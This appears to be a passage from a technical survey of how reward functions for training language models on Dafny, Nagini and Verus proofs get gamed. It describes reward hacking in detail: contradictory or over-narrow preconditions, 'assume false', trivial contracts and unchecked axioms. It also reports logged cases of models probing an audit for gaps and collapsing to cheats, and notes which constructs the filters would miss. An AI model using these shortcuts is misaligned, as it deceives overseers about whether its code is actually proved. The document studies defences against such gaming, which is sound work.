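Empty contracts became rare. The developers examined 115 failures of the 3B model and classified 4 as trivial, 51 as unprovable and 60 as weaker than the reference.

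### When the reference is too narrow

Both implications begin with R_pre, so they don't constrain the generated specification on inputs that the reference excludes. Suppose the reference for `Divide100` required x to divide 100. A model would get the full subset reward whether it copied the clause or left it out. A wider precondition earns no extra reward, and a model that has just learned to imitate such references will presumably copy the clause.

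A contradictory reference is worse, because if R_pre is false, both implications hold for any generated contract, including one with `requires false`. Claude's references had to be accepted by a verifier, as Houdini's Java contracts did, and people only spot-checked the results. Claude is much less likely than Houdini to produce a contradictory precondition, but Dafny would have accepted one.

A model can nonetheless improve on its reference. In the grid example, the model trained with the subset reward wrote a contract that no longer requires a p to exist and guarantees that there is none when the result is (−1, −1). *Re:Form* calls this contract strictly stronger than the reference, but as printed it isn't quite, because it allows results such as (−1, 3), which the reference rules out. One clause covers the case where both coordinates are −1 and another the case where neither is, so (−1,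 3) satisfies both clauses whatever the grid contains.

In another case the reference precondition is arguably too permissive. The program processes weather readings, and the reference requires every value to be at least −273.15. That is absolute zero in degrees Celsius, which is a sensible limit for temperatures but an odd one for humidity and air pressure. The generated contract requires humidity and pressure to be at least zero and sets no limit on temperatures. A reading with a humidity of −10 can satisfy the reference but not the generated contract. This refutes the upper implication, so the contract cannot receive the subset reward, and the developers list it among the weak specifications. But no working instrument reports negative humidity, so the model's precondition seems better than the reference on that point.

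### SpecRL: tests with altered outputs

SpecRL needs no reference contract to score an attempt. It treats a contract as a rule about pairs of an input x and an output y, and the contract admits a pair when

Pre(x) ⟹ Post(x, y)

is true. For an excluded input the implication holds whatever y is, so a contract that excludes an input admits any output for it, however absurd. An over-restrictive precondition and a loose postcondition thus lead to the same measurable fault, a wrong pair that the contract fails to reject.

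The pipeline builds wrong pairs from real executions. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, proposes inputs for a method and is instructed to include some near or outside the method's precondition in the training data. The pipeline then runs the method on each input without verifying anything first, so the precondition does not block any inputs. If the run succeeds, the pipeline records the output. DeepSeek-V3 keeps the input and replaces the output with a plausible wrong one, such as the sum of an array instead of its maximum. Finally, GPT-5.1 looks for kinds of wrong behaviour that the tests might miss, and the pipeline generates further tests for any that GPT-5.1 finds.

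During training, SpecRL turns each generated contract into an executable function and runs it on all the pairs prepared for that program. Huang and colleagues also tried checking each pair with the solver, much as Spec-Harness does for Java. The solver can handle contracts that a computer cannot execute, such as a statement about all integers, but it took eight times as long on average on ten programs. Because they chose execution, they had to leave out methods whose original contracts could not run. They kept 4,396 programs for training.

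Their worked example is `Max`, a method that takes an array `a` of natural numbers and returns its largest element `m`. Its contract amounts to two clauses:

```
requires a.Length > 0
ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] <= m
```

The body returns −1 for an empty array and otherwise scans the elements. The postcondition is too weak because it allows any number that is large enough, so 100 would be an acceptable maximum of [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]. The precondition is also too restrictive, since it excludes the empty array, which the code handles in a separate branch.

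Huang and colleagues compare this loose contract with a full one that has no precondition. Under the full contract, the result is −1 for an empty array and the largest element for any other array. An intermediate contract isolates the effect of the precondition. It keeps `requires a.Length > 0` and adds `ensures m in a[..]`, which means the result is an element of the array. The contract in the last column of the table has a contradictory precondition, `requires a.Length < 0`.

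| Input and altered output | Loose | Exact, but only for non-empty arrays | Full | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], 14 | admitted | rejected | rejected | admitted |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], 100 | admitted | rejected | rejected | admitted |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], 3 | rejected | rejected | rejected | admitted |
| [ ], 99 | admitted | admitted | rejected | admitted |
| Share rejected | 1/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 | 0/4 |

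The contract in the third column describes the maximum of a non-empty array perfectly, but it loses a quarter of the score because it allows the answer 99 for an empty array. Without the last test, which uses an empty array, the same contract would score 3/3 despite its precondition.

### What each shortcut earns

SpecRL pays in four stages, and an attempt that fails one stage gets nothing for the later ones. It earns 0.05 if its output contains a readable Dafny program, 0.15 if the program compiles, 0.30 if Dafny verifies it, and up to 0.50 for the tests, in proportion to the share of wrong pairs that the contract rejects. A verified contract therefore earns

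0.05 + 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.50 × share rejected

The loose contract for `Max` earns 0.625, the exact one for non-empty arrays 0.875, and the full one 1.00. An honest attempt that compiles but fails to verify, perhaps because one loop invariant is slightly wrong, earns 0.20. A contradictory precondition rejects no wrong pair, so it earns nothing for the tests, but it makes verification trivial and would earn 0.50 if no other rule applied.

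Whether 0.50 is attractive depends on the competition. Like Re:Form, SpecRL trains with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares several attempts at the same program. An attempt with reward r gets the advantage

(r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. SpecRL uses groups of eight. Suppose seven honest attempts compile but fail to verify, while the eighth has a contradictory precondition. The mean is then 0.2375. The contradictory attempt lies about two and a half standard deviations above it, and all seven honest attempts lie below.

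The same comparison holds over many programs. If an honest contract that verifies earned 0.625 on average, like the loose one for `Max`, a model would need more than 70% of its honest attempts to verify to match a steady 0.50. SpecRL starts from Re:Form's models as they stood after imitation training. On Re:Form's held-out programs, the models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters got 34% to 53% verified.

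Huang and colleagues therefore give zero to any attempt with a trivial contract, such as `ensures true`, `ensures x == x` or `requires false`. Withholding only the test reward would not help, because a contradictory contract already gets none. Its total reward has to fall below the 0.20 that an honest failure gets. In the group of eight, a zero lowers the mean to 0.175 and reverses the signs, so the honest attempts become more likely. Huang and colleagues report that without this rule, training quickly collapsed to trivial contracts. They don't report how many of these were `requires false`.

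They also do not specify how the filter recognises a trivial contract. Their examples are consistent with either a list of textual patterns or a query to the solver. The difference matters for `requires a.Length < 0`, which no array satisfies. A filter that searched for the text `requires false` would miss it, and the attempt would keep its 0.50. A semantic filter would catch it by using Dafny to prove that the precondition implies `false`. Neither filter would catch `requires a.Length == 1000`. That condition is not contradictory, because some arrays satisfy it, but it excludes both test arrays for `Max` and receives the same 0.50.

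Assumption statements need an even stricter rule, because an attempt that uses one could earn the maximum reward. With `assume false;` at the start of the body, Dafny would verify the full contract for `Max` without a real proof. The tests evaluate only the contract, which is flawless, so the attempt would earn 1.00. SpecRL gives zero to any attempt that contains an assumption statement or changes the code or the method's signature. A plain text search can find the keyword `assume`. The published rule does not mention lemmas declared without a proof, which Dafny also accepts without checking.

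No filter applies to a precondition that is merely too strict, and the reward can favour writing one. On `Max`, excluding the empty array lowers the reward from 1.00 to 0.875, whereas failing to prove the full contract lowers it to 0.20. Suppose a model can always prove the exact contract for non-empty arrays and can prove the full one with probability p. The full contract then receives an average reward of 0.20 + 0.80p, which exceeds 0.875 only if p is above 0.84. The extra case is easy for `Max`, so p should be close to 1. But if certain inputs are the hard part of a proof, a model gets a higher average reward by excluding them, unless the trainers fix the contract beforehand or enough of the tests use those inputs.

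### Results against a reference-based reward

To compare the two kinds of reward, Huang and colleagues trained each of four models twice on the same programs. One run used SpecRL's reward. The other kept the first three stages of that reward but replaced the tests with Re:Form's comparison, which gives either full reward or none. They evaluated the resulting models on 232 DafnyComp programs, which neither run had used for training.

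Before reinforcement learning, 5.4% of the 7B model's programs verified. Training raised this to 7.8% with Re:Form's reference comparison and 10.4% with SpecRL's tests. The model's contracts rejected 18.2% of the wrong pairs before training, 17.6% after training with Re:Form and 24.3% after training with SpecRL. SpecRL did better than Re:Form on both measures at every model size. It also did better on Re:Form's own measure, with 5.9% of the 7B model's contracts at least as strong as the reference, against 3.0% for Re:Form. GPT-5.1 verified slightly more programs (11.1%) than the 7B model trained with SpecRL, but rejected fewer wrong pairs (19.6%).

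The program `findItem`, which searches a list for an item with a given name, illustrates why a reward with partial credit can do better. The reference specification guarantees only that a reported match is real, and it rejects 2 of 8 wrong pairs. The model trained on the comparison added a guarantee about the first item in the list, which raised the number rejected to 5. That contract was already stronger than the reference, so the comparison gave it the full reward, and further improvement would have earned nothing more. The contract from SpecRL's model guarantees a match exactly when one exists anywhere in the list, and it rejects all 8 wrong pairs. The same holds for preconditions. If the loose contract for `Max` were the reference, a copy of it would get the full reward from the comparison but only 0.625 from SpecRL.

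The 24.3% includes wrong pairs rejected by any contract that compiles, whether or not Dafny verifies it. Only 10.4% of the programs verified. Even if their contracts rejected every wrong pair, they would account for 10.4 of the 24.3 points, so at least 13.9 points come from contracts that Dafny did not verify. The score also combines preconditions and postconditions, which the Java scores separate, so it cannot show whether the trained models excluded fewer inputs.

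The rise in verified programs is some indirect evidence about preconditions. DafnyComp's programs chain several functions, so most methods have callers, unlike those in the Java benchmarks. Huang and colleagues attribute the rise to stronger contracts on the inner methods, which provide more facts for proofs of the outer methods. A less restrictive precondition on an inner method also helps, since more calls satisfy it.

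SpecRL also reports results for the 1.5B model with one stage of the reward removed at a time. With the complete reward, 4.4% of programs verified and 22.2% of pairs were rejected. Without the tests, these figures fell to 4.2% and 19.1%. Without the verification stage, only 1.6% of programs verified, fewer than before reinforcement learning, but the share of rejected pairs rose to 29.4%. All of SpecRL's tests contain wrong outputs, so a contract too strong for the code to satisfy can still score well on them. For example, `ensures false` without a precondition rejects every one.

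### Judging a contract by what the code does

SpecRL treats every recorded output as correct. The optimised build of the Rust function `average` from earlier returns 22 for 200 and 100. A pipeline like SpecRL's would record 22, and might well choose 150, the true average, as its plausible wrong output. A contract that requires the true average for all inputs would fail to verify against this code. Adding the precondition `a + b <= 255` would make it verify, but the contract would then allow any output for 200 and 100, so it would fail to reject 150 and lose that test. To get a full score, a contract would have to describe the overflow, and so certify the bug as correct behaviour.

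Correct code also causes problems if it runs on inputs that nobody meant it to handle. Binary search, for example, runs on unsorted arrays. When searching for 5 in [5, 1, 3], a typical version looks at the middle element, discards everything before it and reports that 5 is absent. The pipeline can record that answer and alter it. A contract that requires a sorted array admits the altered answer, so the reasonable precondition lowers the reward. To earn a full score, the contract would have to describe what binary search happens to do with unsorted data. Division by zero causes no such problem, because the run crashes and leaves no output to alter. SpecRL's tests thus penalise a precondition for excluding inputs on which the code runs, and these are often but not always inputs that it should handle.

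*Re:Form*'s references have a similar origin, because Claude derived them from code and not from a statement of what the code was for. The paper acknowledges that a proof against such a contract leaves part of the problem open. It proposes a larger scheme in which one specification would come from the user's plain-language request and another from the code, and a verifier would check that the two are equivalent. A precondition that hides a fault in the code would then differ from the one derived from the request. *Re:Form* trains models only for the part of this scheme that derives specifications from code.

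## Reinforcement learning with a fixed specification and an audit

Re:Form and SpecRL let the model write the specification and then try to measure how good it is. Ma and colleagues avoid that measurement by giving the model a finished specification, asking it for the code and the proof, and requiring it to return the specification unchanged. The model therefore cannot narrow the precondition, as long as something checks each submission for changes.

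### Two benchmarks and two tasks

The Dafny programs come from *DafnyBench*, a benchmark by Loughridge, Sun and colleagues (2024). They collected 782 verified programs, most of them from GitHub, deleted the loop invariants and assertions, and asked language models to put them back. An attempt counted only if Dafny verified the program, every `requires` and `ensures` clause was still there, and the model had used neither `assume false` nor `{:verify false}`, an attribute that switches verification off. The best model they tested, Claude 3 Opus, solved 68% of the programs in up to ten attempts each, while Dafny could verify 27% without the deleted invariants and assertions. The rule for counting attempts already contained both parts of the later audit, but the benchmark used it to grade finished attempts, and it named only two of the ways to skip a proof.

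The Python programs come from a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and feature requests. For each one, *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) supplies a formal description of the behaviour the fix should produce, with one version written for Nagini, a verifier for Python.

Ma and colleagues derive two tasks from each benchmark. In annotation repair, the model receives working code with its contract and must write the missing proof annotations. In code generation, it receives only the contract and must write both the code and the proof. The model works as an agent for up to 20 turns. It can run the verifier, run the program, call the audit on a draft, and submit as often as it likes. The episode's result is its best submission.

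### Comparing the contract

The audit extracts the specification from every submission and compares its signatures, preconditions, postconditions, termination measures and type declarations with those the model received. It compares parsed clauses, so spacing, comments and the order of independent clauses do not affect the result. In one logged episode, a submission omitted the old-style semicolons after the clauses and still passed.

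The audit rejects changes to the content of a clause, as well as added or missing clauses. If `average` were one of the tasks, the audit would reject the extra clause `a + b <= 255` and the contradictory pair `a < b` and `b < a`. It only has to detect that these clauses are new, not determine whether they are over-restrictive or contradictory, or whether the inputs they exclude matter. Assertions inside the body are still allowed because the verifier has to prove them.

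### Constructs that make a verifier skip a proof

A model with a fixed contract can still insert an assumption. The other half of the audit therefore searches each submission for constructs that make the verifier accept something unproved. Ma and colleagues name three families of these constructs but do not list the constructs for each language. The features of Dafny and Nagini show what belongs in each family.

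Unchecked assumptions are the simplest case. Dafny provides them through the `assume` statement and Nagini through the `Assume` function. Programmers normally use them as temporary placeholders in unfinished proofs.

Another family states a fact or a contract and omits the proof. In Dafny this can be a lemma without a body, usually marked `{:axiom}`, or a method marked `{:extern}`, whose code is in another language such as C#. In Nagini, the marker `@ContractOnly` makes the verifier use a function's contract and ignore its body. Such declarations are normal when verified code calls an unverified library. *SWE-Proof* gives an example from the web framework Django, in which a fix calls an existing function that deletes a database row. The declaration specifies that the function returns a non-negative count and may refuse the deletion, and Nagini assumes this without proof.

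The remaining family excludes part of a program from verification. Dafny's `{:verify false}` does this for a single method, which is useful when a slow proof holds up other work.

The search ignores comments and text strings. It also ignores any construct that the given program already contained, because many legitimate specifications need such constructs. The Nagini specifications in *SWE-Proof* contain 264 trusted declarations across 137 of the 500 issues.

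The audit's comparison is more reliable than its search. The comparison checks against a known correct answer, whereas the search finds only what is on its list, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their logs, a model looked for a gap after the audit rejected `assume false`. It considered at length whether a plain `assume` with a more specific condition would pass, because the list of banned constructs it recalled did not include plain `assume`. It ran out of space before it could try.

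### Four submissions and their scores

The score begins with partial credit. Ma and colleagues sort proof obligations into five categories: postconditions, preconditions at call sites, safety (such as array bounds), loop invariants, and termination. For each category c, N_c is the number of obligations that the task requires and e_c is the number of failures that the verifier reports for the submission. The share discharged is

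r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c

and the obligation ratio Ω is a weighted average over the categories that the task uses:

Ω = Σ w_c r_c / Σ w_c

In code generation, postconditions have weight 1, preconditions and safety 0.5, and invariants and termination 0.25. In annotation repair, which focuses on missing invariants, invariants have weight 1, postconditions 0.5, and the rest 0.25. A program that does not compile gets an Ω of 0.

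The audit and the verifier's verdict then adjust the result:

score = Ω − 1.0 × [contract changed] − 3.0 × [proof skipped] + 2.0 × [verified and audit passed]

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

A linear search shows how this works. The method has to return the position of the first x in an array, or the array's length if there is none:

```
method Find(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (n: int)
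    ensures 0 <= n <= a.Length
    ensures n < a.Length ==> a[n] == x
    ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < n ==> a[k] != x
```

Suppose the task's only obligations are these three postconditions. A complete solution scans the array from the left with two invariants, that `n` stays in range and that no earlier element equals x. If the model omits the second invariant, the code is still correct, but Dafny cannot prove the last postcondition.

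A cheating solution can omit the loop. With the extra clause `requires a.Length == 0`, the single line `n := 0;` meets all three postconditions, because an empty array has nothing to find. Without that clause, `n := 0; assume false;` verifies under the original contract.

| Submission | Dafny's verdict | Ω | Adjustment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete proof | verified | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Correct code, one invariant missing | rejected | 2/3 | none | 0.67 |
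| `requires a.Length == 0` added | verified | 1 | −1, no bonus | 0 |
| `assume false` in the body | verified | 1 | −3, no bonus | −2 |

Like the systems in the previous section, this one trains with GRPO, so only reward differences within a group matter. If seven honest partial proofs in a group of eight score 0.67 and one narrowed contract scores 0, the mean is 0.58, so training makes the narrowed contract less likely.

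A changed contract scores between −1 and 0, and an honest attempt between 0 and 1, so the narrowed `Find` ties with an honest program that doesn't compile. An episode with no submission scores −1.5, which is lower than the score for changing the contract but higher than the score for skipping a proof. In a group where most episodes end without a submission, a narrowed contract would therefore score above the mean, and training would reinforce it.

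An episode is scored by its best submission, so a better submission also erases an earlier penalty. In one log, a model submitted an empty program, apparently by accident. Dafny verified it because it contained nothing to prove, and the audit changed the score to −0.6. On the next turn the model submitted a real proof, and the episode ended with the full 3 points. This scoring lets a model recover from mistakes, but it also lets a model test what the audit accepts with little risk to its final score.

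### Counting obligations before the episode starts

Before the episode begins, Ma and colleagues run the verifier on the given program and record how many obligations of each kind it leaves open. Ω uses these fixed counts, so a model can't raise it by adding easy obligations. If Ω were instead the share of a submission's *own* obligations that Dafny could prove, padding would work. The partial proof of `Find` discharges two of its three postconditions, and adding ten copies of the invariant `true` would bring it to 12 of 13, or 92%, without any progress on the proof.

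Annotation repair needs an additional measure because a contract does not include the intermediate facts that a proof depends on. Ma and colleagues therefore take invariants and assertions from a reference proof, hide them from the model, and test whether the model's own annotations imply them. They first inserted each hidden invariant into the loop as another invariant. But a verifier may assume all of a loop's invariants while checking that an iteration preserves them, so each hidden invariant helped to prove itself, and programs with meaningless annotations passed most of the tests. When Ma and colleagues inserted the hidden facts as separate assertions instead, such programs passed only about a third as many tests.

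A similar problem remains in the partial credit for code generation. In one logged episode, the task was to find two array elements with a given sum. The model wrote a loop that runs while `i < j` and gave it an invariant that includes `i < j`. When the loop ends, its condition is false but Dafny still assumes the invariant, so the assumptions contradict each other and everything after the loop holds vacuously. Dafny reported no error for an `assert false` placed there, though it did report that the loop breaks its invariants. Ω was still 1, so the task's fixed counts evidently included no invariants.

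That program used the wrong algorithm. Two turns later the model submitted a correct program without invariants, which scored 0.67. A vacuous proof therefore earned more partial credit than correct code. The damage is limited because the bonus of 2 requires complete verification, which a broken invariant prevents. The audit cannot detect this problem, since the model neither changed the contract nor made any explicit assumptions.

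### What training achieved

The main results are for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model. Ma and colleagues evaluated it on programs held out from training, and counted a program only if it verified and passed the audit.

| Training signal | DafnyBench, code generation | DafnyBench, annotation repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 67.4% |
| Imitation of reference proofs | 53.2% | 60.9% |
| One point for a verified, audited program | 71.0% | 75.2% |
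| Full score | 93.5% | 76.7% |

On *SWE-Proof*, code generation rose from 56.3% to 100% and annotation repair from 3.1% to 68.8%. The model trained on Dafny also improved at code generation on a set of Verus programs, from 17.2% to 36.6%, although its training included no Rust.

Both runs included the audit, so the 22.5-point gap between the one-point reward and the full score shows the value of partial credit, not of the audit. All these figures are somewhat optimistic because Ma and colleagues picked each run's best checkpoint by its result on the same held-out programs.

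The 100% applies only to a task in which the model writes a Nagini program that captures the required behaviour and doesn't change the project's own code. When Ma and colleagues also asked for a change to the project, the trained model's patches passed the project's hidden tests for 72.5% of the held-out issues, up from 59.6%. In the same evaluation, 87.2% of the Nagini programs verified.

### How often the audit failed submissions

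At the start of training on DafnyBench, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on model size. The failure rate fell in every run, to nearly zero for the 35B model. On *SWE-Proof* code generation, the failure rate ended at 0.4%.

These rates combine every kind of change to the specification, and in annotation repair they also include changes to the given code, so they do not measure how often models narrow preconditions. The logs contain several innocent failures. One model replaced a `for` loop with an equivalent `while` loop, and another pasted its own reasoning into the program. Ma and colleagues do not report how many failures involved a `requires` clause.

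They also report no run without the audit, so their results cannot show how often a model would have learned to cheat, or how much of the fall is due to the penalties. SpecRL's developers trained a model without their filter, and it collapsed to trivial contracts, but that model wrote its own contracts instead of being given them. Part of the improvement in the table may also come from the model learning to leave the contract alone, because an untrained model that proves a program but edits its contract counts as a failure.

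### When the given contract is wrong

An exact comparison makes sense only if the original contract is worth keeping. It also rejects harmless changes. Rewriting `requires 0 < n` as `requires n > 0` changes the parsed clause and would presumably fail. Removing an unnecessary precondition would presumably fail too, even though it would make the contract stronger. These rejections matter little for training, because a model can copy the original clause.

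Faults in the original specification matter more. If the task were `average` with `a + b <= 255` already in its contract, the model would earn 3 points for the clumsy formula and lose the bonus if it removed the clause. The way DafnyBench was built doesn't exclude such contracts. Loughridge and colleagues kept GitHub programs that Dafny verified and that had postconditions and proof hints, but none of these criteria limits how strict a precondition may be.

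The episode in which the model considered a plain `assume` began with a faulty contract of a different kind. The program is a student exercise with a method `q`, which takes two natural numbers:

```
requires y - x > 2
ensures x < z*z < y
```

The precondition of `q` allows the inputs 4 and 8, for which the method would have to return a natural number whose square lies strictly between them. No such number exists, so no genuine implementation of `q` can verify. The exercise uses this flaw to prove that 1 equals 2.

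The model determined that the task was impossible and wrote `assume false`. Dafny then reported every obligation as proved. The submission also left out another method of the given program, so both penalties applied and it scored 1 − 1 − 3 = −3.

A sensible programmer would repair `q` by *strengthening* its precondition, for example by requiring a square between x and y. The audit forbids this repair, just as it would forbid the limit that some C functions need to rule out overflow. The program was in the held-out set of 124, of which the trained model solved 116, so it must be one of the eight failures unless the model found an exploit that the audit missed.

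### How SWE-Proof checks its own contracts

In *SWE-Proof*, language models wrote the contracts, but with access to the correct fix and the tests. The benchmark includes a contract only after a series of checks, two of which concern preconditions.

For the first, the verifier must accept a model of the corrected code and reject a model of the original, faulty code under the same contract. This rules out a contradictory precondition, because the faulty code would verify under it too. It also catches trusted declarations that contradict each other, if the proof uses them. An over-restrictive precondition can still pass if some of the inputs it allows expose the fault.

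The other check is a set of test implementations, each labelled with the verdict the verifier should give. Some use the code much as the project's own tests do, and if the verifier rejects one of these, the precondition is too strict. Only 533 of the 5,030 Nagini cases are of this kind, about one per issue. Another 3,531 are wrong implementations that the verifier should reject. The benchmark tests much more thoroughly for contracts that guarantee too little than for overly strict preconditions.

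A program checks each trusted declaration by calling the real library function on many inputs and comparing its behaviour with the declaration. Agents also search for inputs that violate the declaration, and a single violation is enough to reject it. Passing these checks is strong evidence that a declaration is correct, but not proof, because an untested input could still violate it.

### Agents that write their own specifications and axioms

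Ma, Mikek and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8 without a supplied contract. The model received only the issue and the project's code, and had to write both a specification and an implementation that verified against it. It did this for all 500 issues in Nagini, in Lean, and in Velvet, a verifier built inside Lean.

Three language models then tried to refute each specification. They ran alternative implementations through the verifier and called the real library functions to test the axioms, which are the agent's unproved statements about existing code. A specification passed if a majority accepted it on all five points below.

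| Result | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition excludes inputs that the corrected code handles | 5.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Axiom is false, or describes code that the fix changes | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Contract rejects correct behaviour | 11.2% | 12.4% | 15.6% |
| Contract accepts a faulty implementation | 5.6% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Specification omits part of what the issue requires | 52.2% | 38.0% | 37.2% |
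| Passed on every point | 46.0% | 60.0% | 61.4% |

Only 25 of the 500 Nagini specifications and 4 of the Lean ones had over-restrictive preconditions. In the Java experiments, at least 13% of Claude Code's tasks on one benchmark ended with a precondition that was too strict. The agents here had a description of the problem and the surrounding code, which the Java agents lacked, and they were not being trained on the verifier's verdict. The models, languages and methods of judging also differ, so the comparison is loose. A panel of language models can also miss an input that a precondition excludes, and the developers describe its verdicts as evidence, not proof.

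The 5% failure rate for axioms in Nagini may understate the problem, because a specification without axioms cannot fail this check. The benchmark's own Nagini specifications need at least one axiom for 27% of the issues. If the agents used axioms about as often, nearly a fifth of their specifications with axioms contained a bad one. Lean specifications can usually define a library function or leave it as a variable, and the benchmark needs only three axioms in Lean for all 500 issues.

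By far the most common fault was leaving functions without contracts. A real fix often involves several functions, and the agents wrote accurate contracts for only some of them. Omitting a contract exempts a function's code from proof as completely as `requires false` would, but checking the existing preconditions cannot reveal the omission. This result does not show that the agents were avoiding hard proofs, since they may have misjudged how far the issue extended.

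Writing a specification also did not measurably help the agents. Without one, Claude Opus 4.8 produced patches that passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of the issues. When it first wrote and verified its own specification, the figure was between 83.8% and 85.6%, depending on the language. With the benchmark's specification, it was between 94.0% and 96.2%. Part of that gain comes from learning which functions to change, but the pass rate was still about seven points higher with the specification than with that information alone.

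The panel also judged the specifications that the agents had written while producing their patches and had verified their work against. Without seeing the patches or their test results, it rejected 92.3% of the specifications for failed patches and 50.5% of those for successful ones.

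## Verus: translated training programs and trusted annotations

An audit like the one for Dafny and Nagini needs a list of the constructs that make a verifier skip a proof. A list for Verus has to allow for many legitimate uses of these constructs, because programmers typically verify only part of a Rust project, as the Verus guide explains.

### What Verus accepts without proof

| Construct | What Verus takes on trust | Ordinary use |
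|---|---|---|
| `assume(A)` | the fact A, from that line on | finding out which fact an unfinished proof still lacks |
| `admit()` | everything, like `assume(false)` | a placeholder for a proof that nobody has written yet |
| `#[verifier::external_body]` on an executable function | that the body meets the contract | printing, device access and other input and output |
| `#[verifier::external_body]` on a proof function | the postcondition, as an axiom | a fact that the rest of the proof builds on |
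| `assume_specification` | a contract for a function defined elsewhere | calls to the standard library |
| `#[verifier::external_trait_specification]` | a contract for every implementation of a trait | calls through an unverified interface |

Rust's standard library function `std::mem::swap`, which exchanges two values, has no contract that Verus can read. Verus's *assume_specification* shows how to supply one in a separate declaration, under which each variable holds after the call what the other held before. Verus's own library, vstd, contains many such declarations, and a program that imports vstd imports them too. A rule against assumed specifications can therefore sensibly cover only those that a submission adds. It should also cover `external_fn_specification`, another attribute that attaches an unproved contract to an existing function.

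A trait is a set of functions that different Rust types can each implement in their own way. An assumed contract for a trait is a large assumption because, as the Verus guide warns, it covers every implementation, including future ones in unverified code. Marking a function `#[verifier::external]` usually involves a smaller assumption. Verus ignores the function and reports an error if verified code tries to call it. Nothing is assumed about the function unless somebody wraps it in another function marked `external_body` or gives it an assumed specification.

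Tests can check some of what the verifier assumes. HAMR is a toolkit that generates code for embedded systems. Its documentation, in *How GUMBO Contracts are Translated to Verus Contracts*, mentions logging helpers and the layer that connects to foreign code as typical uses of `external_body`, and only testing exercises that code.

Verus also has a `--no-cheating` command-line mode. According to Verus' *Attributes*, it flags assume statements and can print a note the programmer has attached to them. The description does not list the other constructs the mode forbids, so anyone who wants to use it in a training pipeline should first test it on `external_body` and `assume_specification`.

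### A contradiction in somebody else's contract

Suppose a Rust library called `gauge` reads a fuel level, and a model declares a contract for it:

```
pub assume_specification [gauge::level] () -> (n: u8)
    ensures
        n <= 100,
        n > 200;

fn average(a: u8, b: u8) -> (m: u8)
    ensures
        m == (a + b) / 2,
{
    let n = gauge::level();
    (a + b) / 2
}
```

No byte is both at most 100 and greater than 200. An author could still write both clauses by mistake, for instance by thinking of percentages in one and raw sensor readings in the other. Because the specification of `gauge::level` is assumed, Verus has no body to check against it. If `gauge::level` were an ordinary verified function, Verus would check its body and reject it, since no returned value could satisfy both clauses.

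As with Dafny's unwritten search method, the contradiction carries over to the caller, where Verus can now prove anything, including that the sum never overflows. Yet `average` keeps its original contract, and its body contains no assume statement. The faulty declaration can even be in a different module from the function it describes. A reviewer who reads only `average` would see nothing wrong except a pointless call to a fuel gauge function.

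A check for contradictory assumptions can find this fault, but it would miss an assumed specification that is false but consistent. If the contract's only guarantee were `n <= 100` and the gauge sometimes returned 255, the check would find no contradiction. Verus would then prove false claims about fuel levels, and someone would have to call the real gauge to discover the error.

### AlphaVerus: verified translations as examples

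Verified Verus programs are scarce. Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024), in *AlphaVerus*, counted fewer than ten public repositories and turned to Dafny, which has been in use longer. They used Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, to translate DafnyBench programs and their contracts into Verus. The model's weights stay fixed, but AlphaVerus adds each round's accepted translations to a pool and draws examples from it for the next round's prompts, so a bad specification that is accepted can affect later ones.

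The process started from 562 Dafny programs, a summary of Verus syntax and five example programs from the Verus repository. For each Dafny program the model writes 256 translations. If Verus rejects them all, the model tries to repair those that are at least syntactically correct, with Verus's error messages as a guide. A tree search decides which attempts to pursue, using the score

(functions verified − 0.1 × errors − 0.03 × warnings) / all functions

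Narrowing the precondition can raise this score as easily as improving the proof. The repair prompt therefore forbids changes to the contract, except to fix overflow errors.

Translations that verify must then pass three filters. The first is a text search that rejects any program containing `assume(false)`, `#[verifier::external]` or a trivial precondition. In the second, the language model compares the Dafny and Verus versions and judges whether their contracts and algorithms match. It does this 32 times, and AlphaVerus discards the translation if enough answers are negative.

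The last filter checks whether a trivial program can satisfy the translated specification. The model receives the specification without the code and gets 32 attempts to write such a program, typically a few lines that return a constant. If Verus accepts one of them, the specification is too easy to satisfy and AlphaVerus discards it. For example, a specification for a sorting function might require the result to be in ascending order but not to have the same length as the input, so a program that returns an empty array would satisfy it. AlphaVerus keeps successful exploits in a separate pool and draws on them as examples for later exploit attempts.

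This test catches any contradictory precondition, because every program that compiles then satisfies the contract. It catches an over-restrictive one only if the inputs still allowed are trivial to handle. A search function that accepts only empty arrays would fail the test, but one limited to arrays of fewer than 100,000 elements would pass, since searching a short array takes the same code as searching a long one. The test may also reject good specifications. A correct implementation of `average` is a single line, so an exploit attempt could well produce it.

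AlphaVerus ended up with 247 translations, 44% of the programs it started from, and 579 exploits. With the translations as examples and the same tree search, Llama solved 33% of the tasks in a Verus version of HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems, compared with 12% with ordinary prompts. People wrote the specifications for that test, so the gain reflects better code and proofs but doesn't show how good the translated contracts are.

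### The same process without the filters

Aggarwal and colleagues also ran the process on 100 programs without the filters. At first, one translation contained `assume(false)`. Verus accepted that translation, which then became an example, and soon the model was putting `assume(false)` into every program. The number of verified translations went up while the number of correct ones levelled off.

Even after that statement was blocked, the model wrote trivial specifications, left small gaps in translated ones, and used rare debugging options, including one that permits infinite loops. A function that never returns cannot return a wrong result, so an endless loop satisfies any postcondition unless Verus also requires a proof of termination.

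This happened without reinforcement learning. Like Houdini, AlphaVerus without filters kept whatever passed the verifier, but it then gave the results to a model as examples to imitate, so one shortcut found by chance could lead to more. Aggarwal and colleagues do not report how many of the shortcuts were preconditions.

### Limits on size

A faithful translation from Dafny to Verus sometimes needs a stronger precondition, because Dafny's integers have no upper limit, whereas those in executable Rust code can overflow. The AlphaVerus prompts are meant to separate reasonable limits from evasive ones. The comparison prompt gives the example of Fibonacci numbers, for which a limit of n ≤ 47 is acceptable and n ≤ 5 is not. The limit of 47 follows from the task because the 47th Fibonacci number is the last that fits into an unsigned 32-bit integer.

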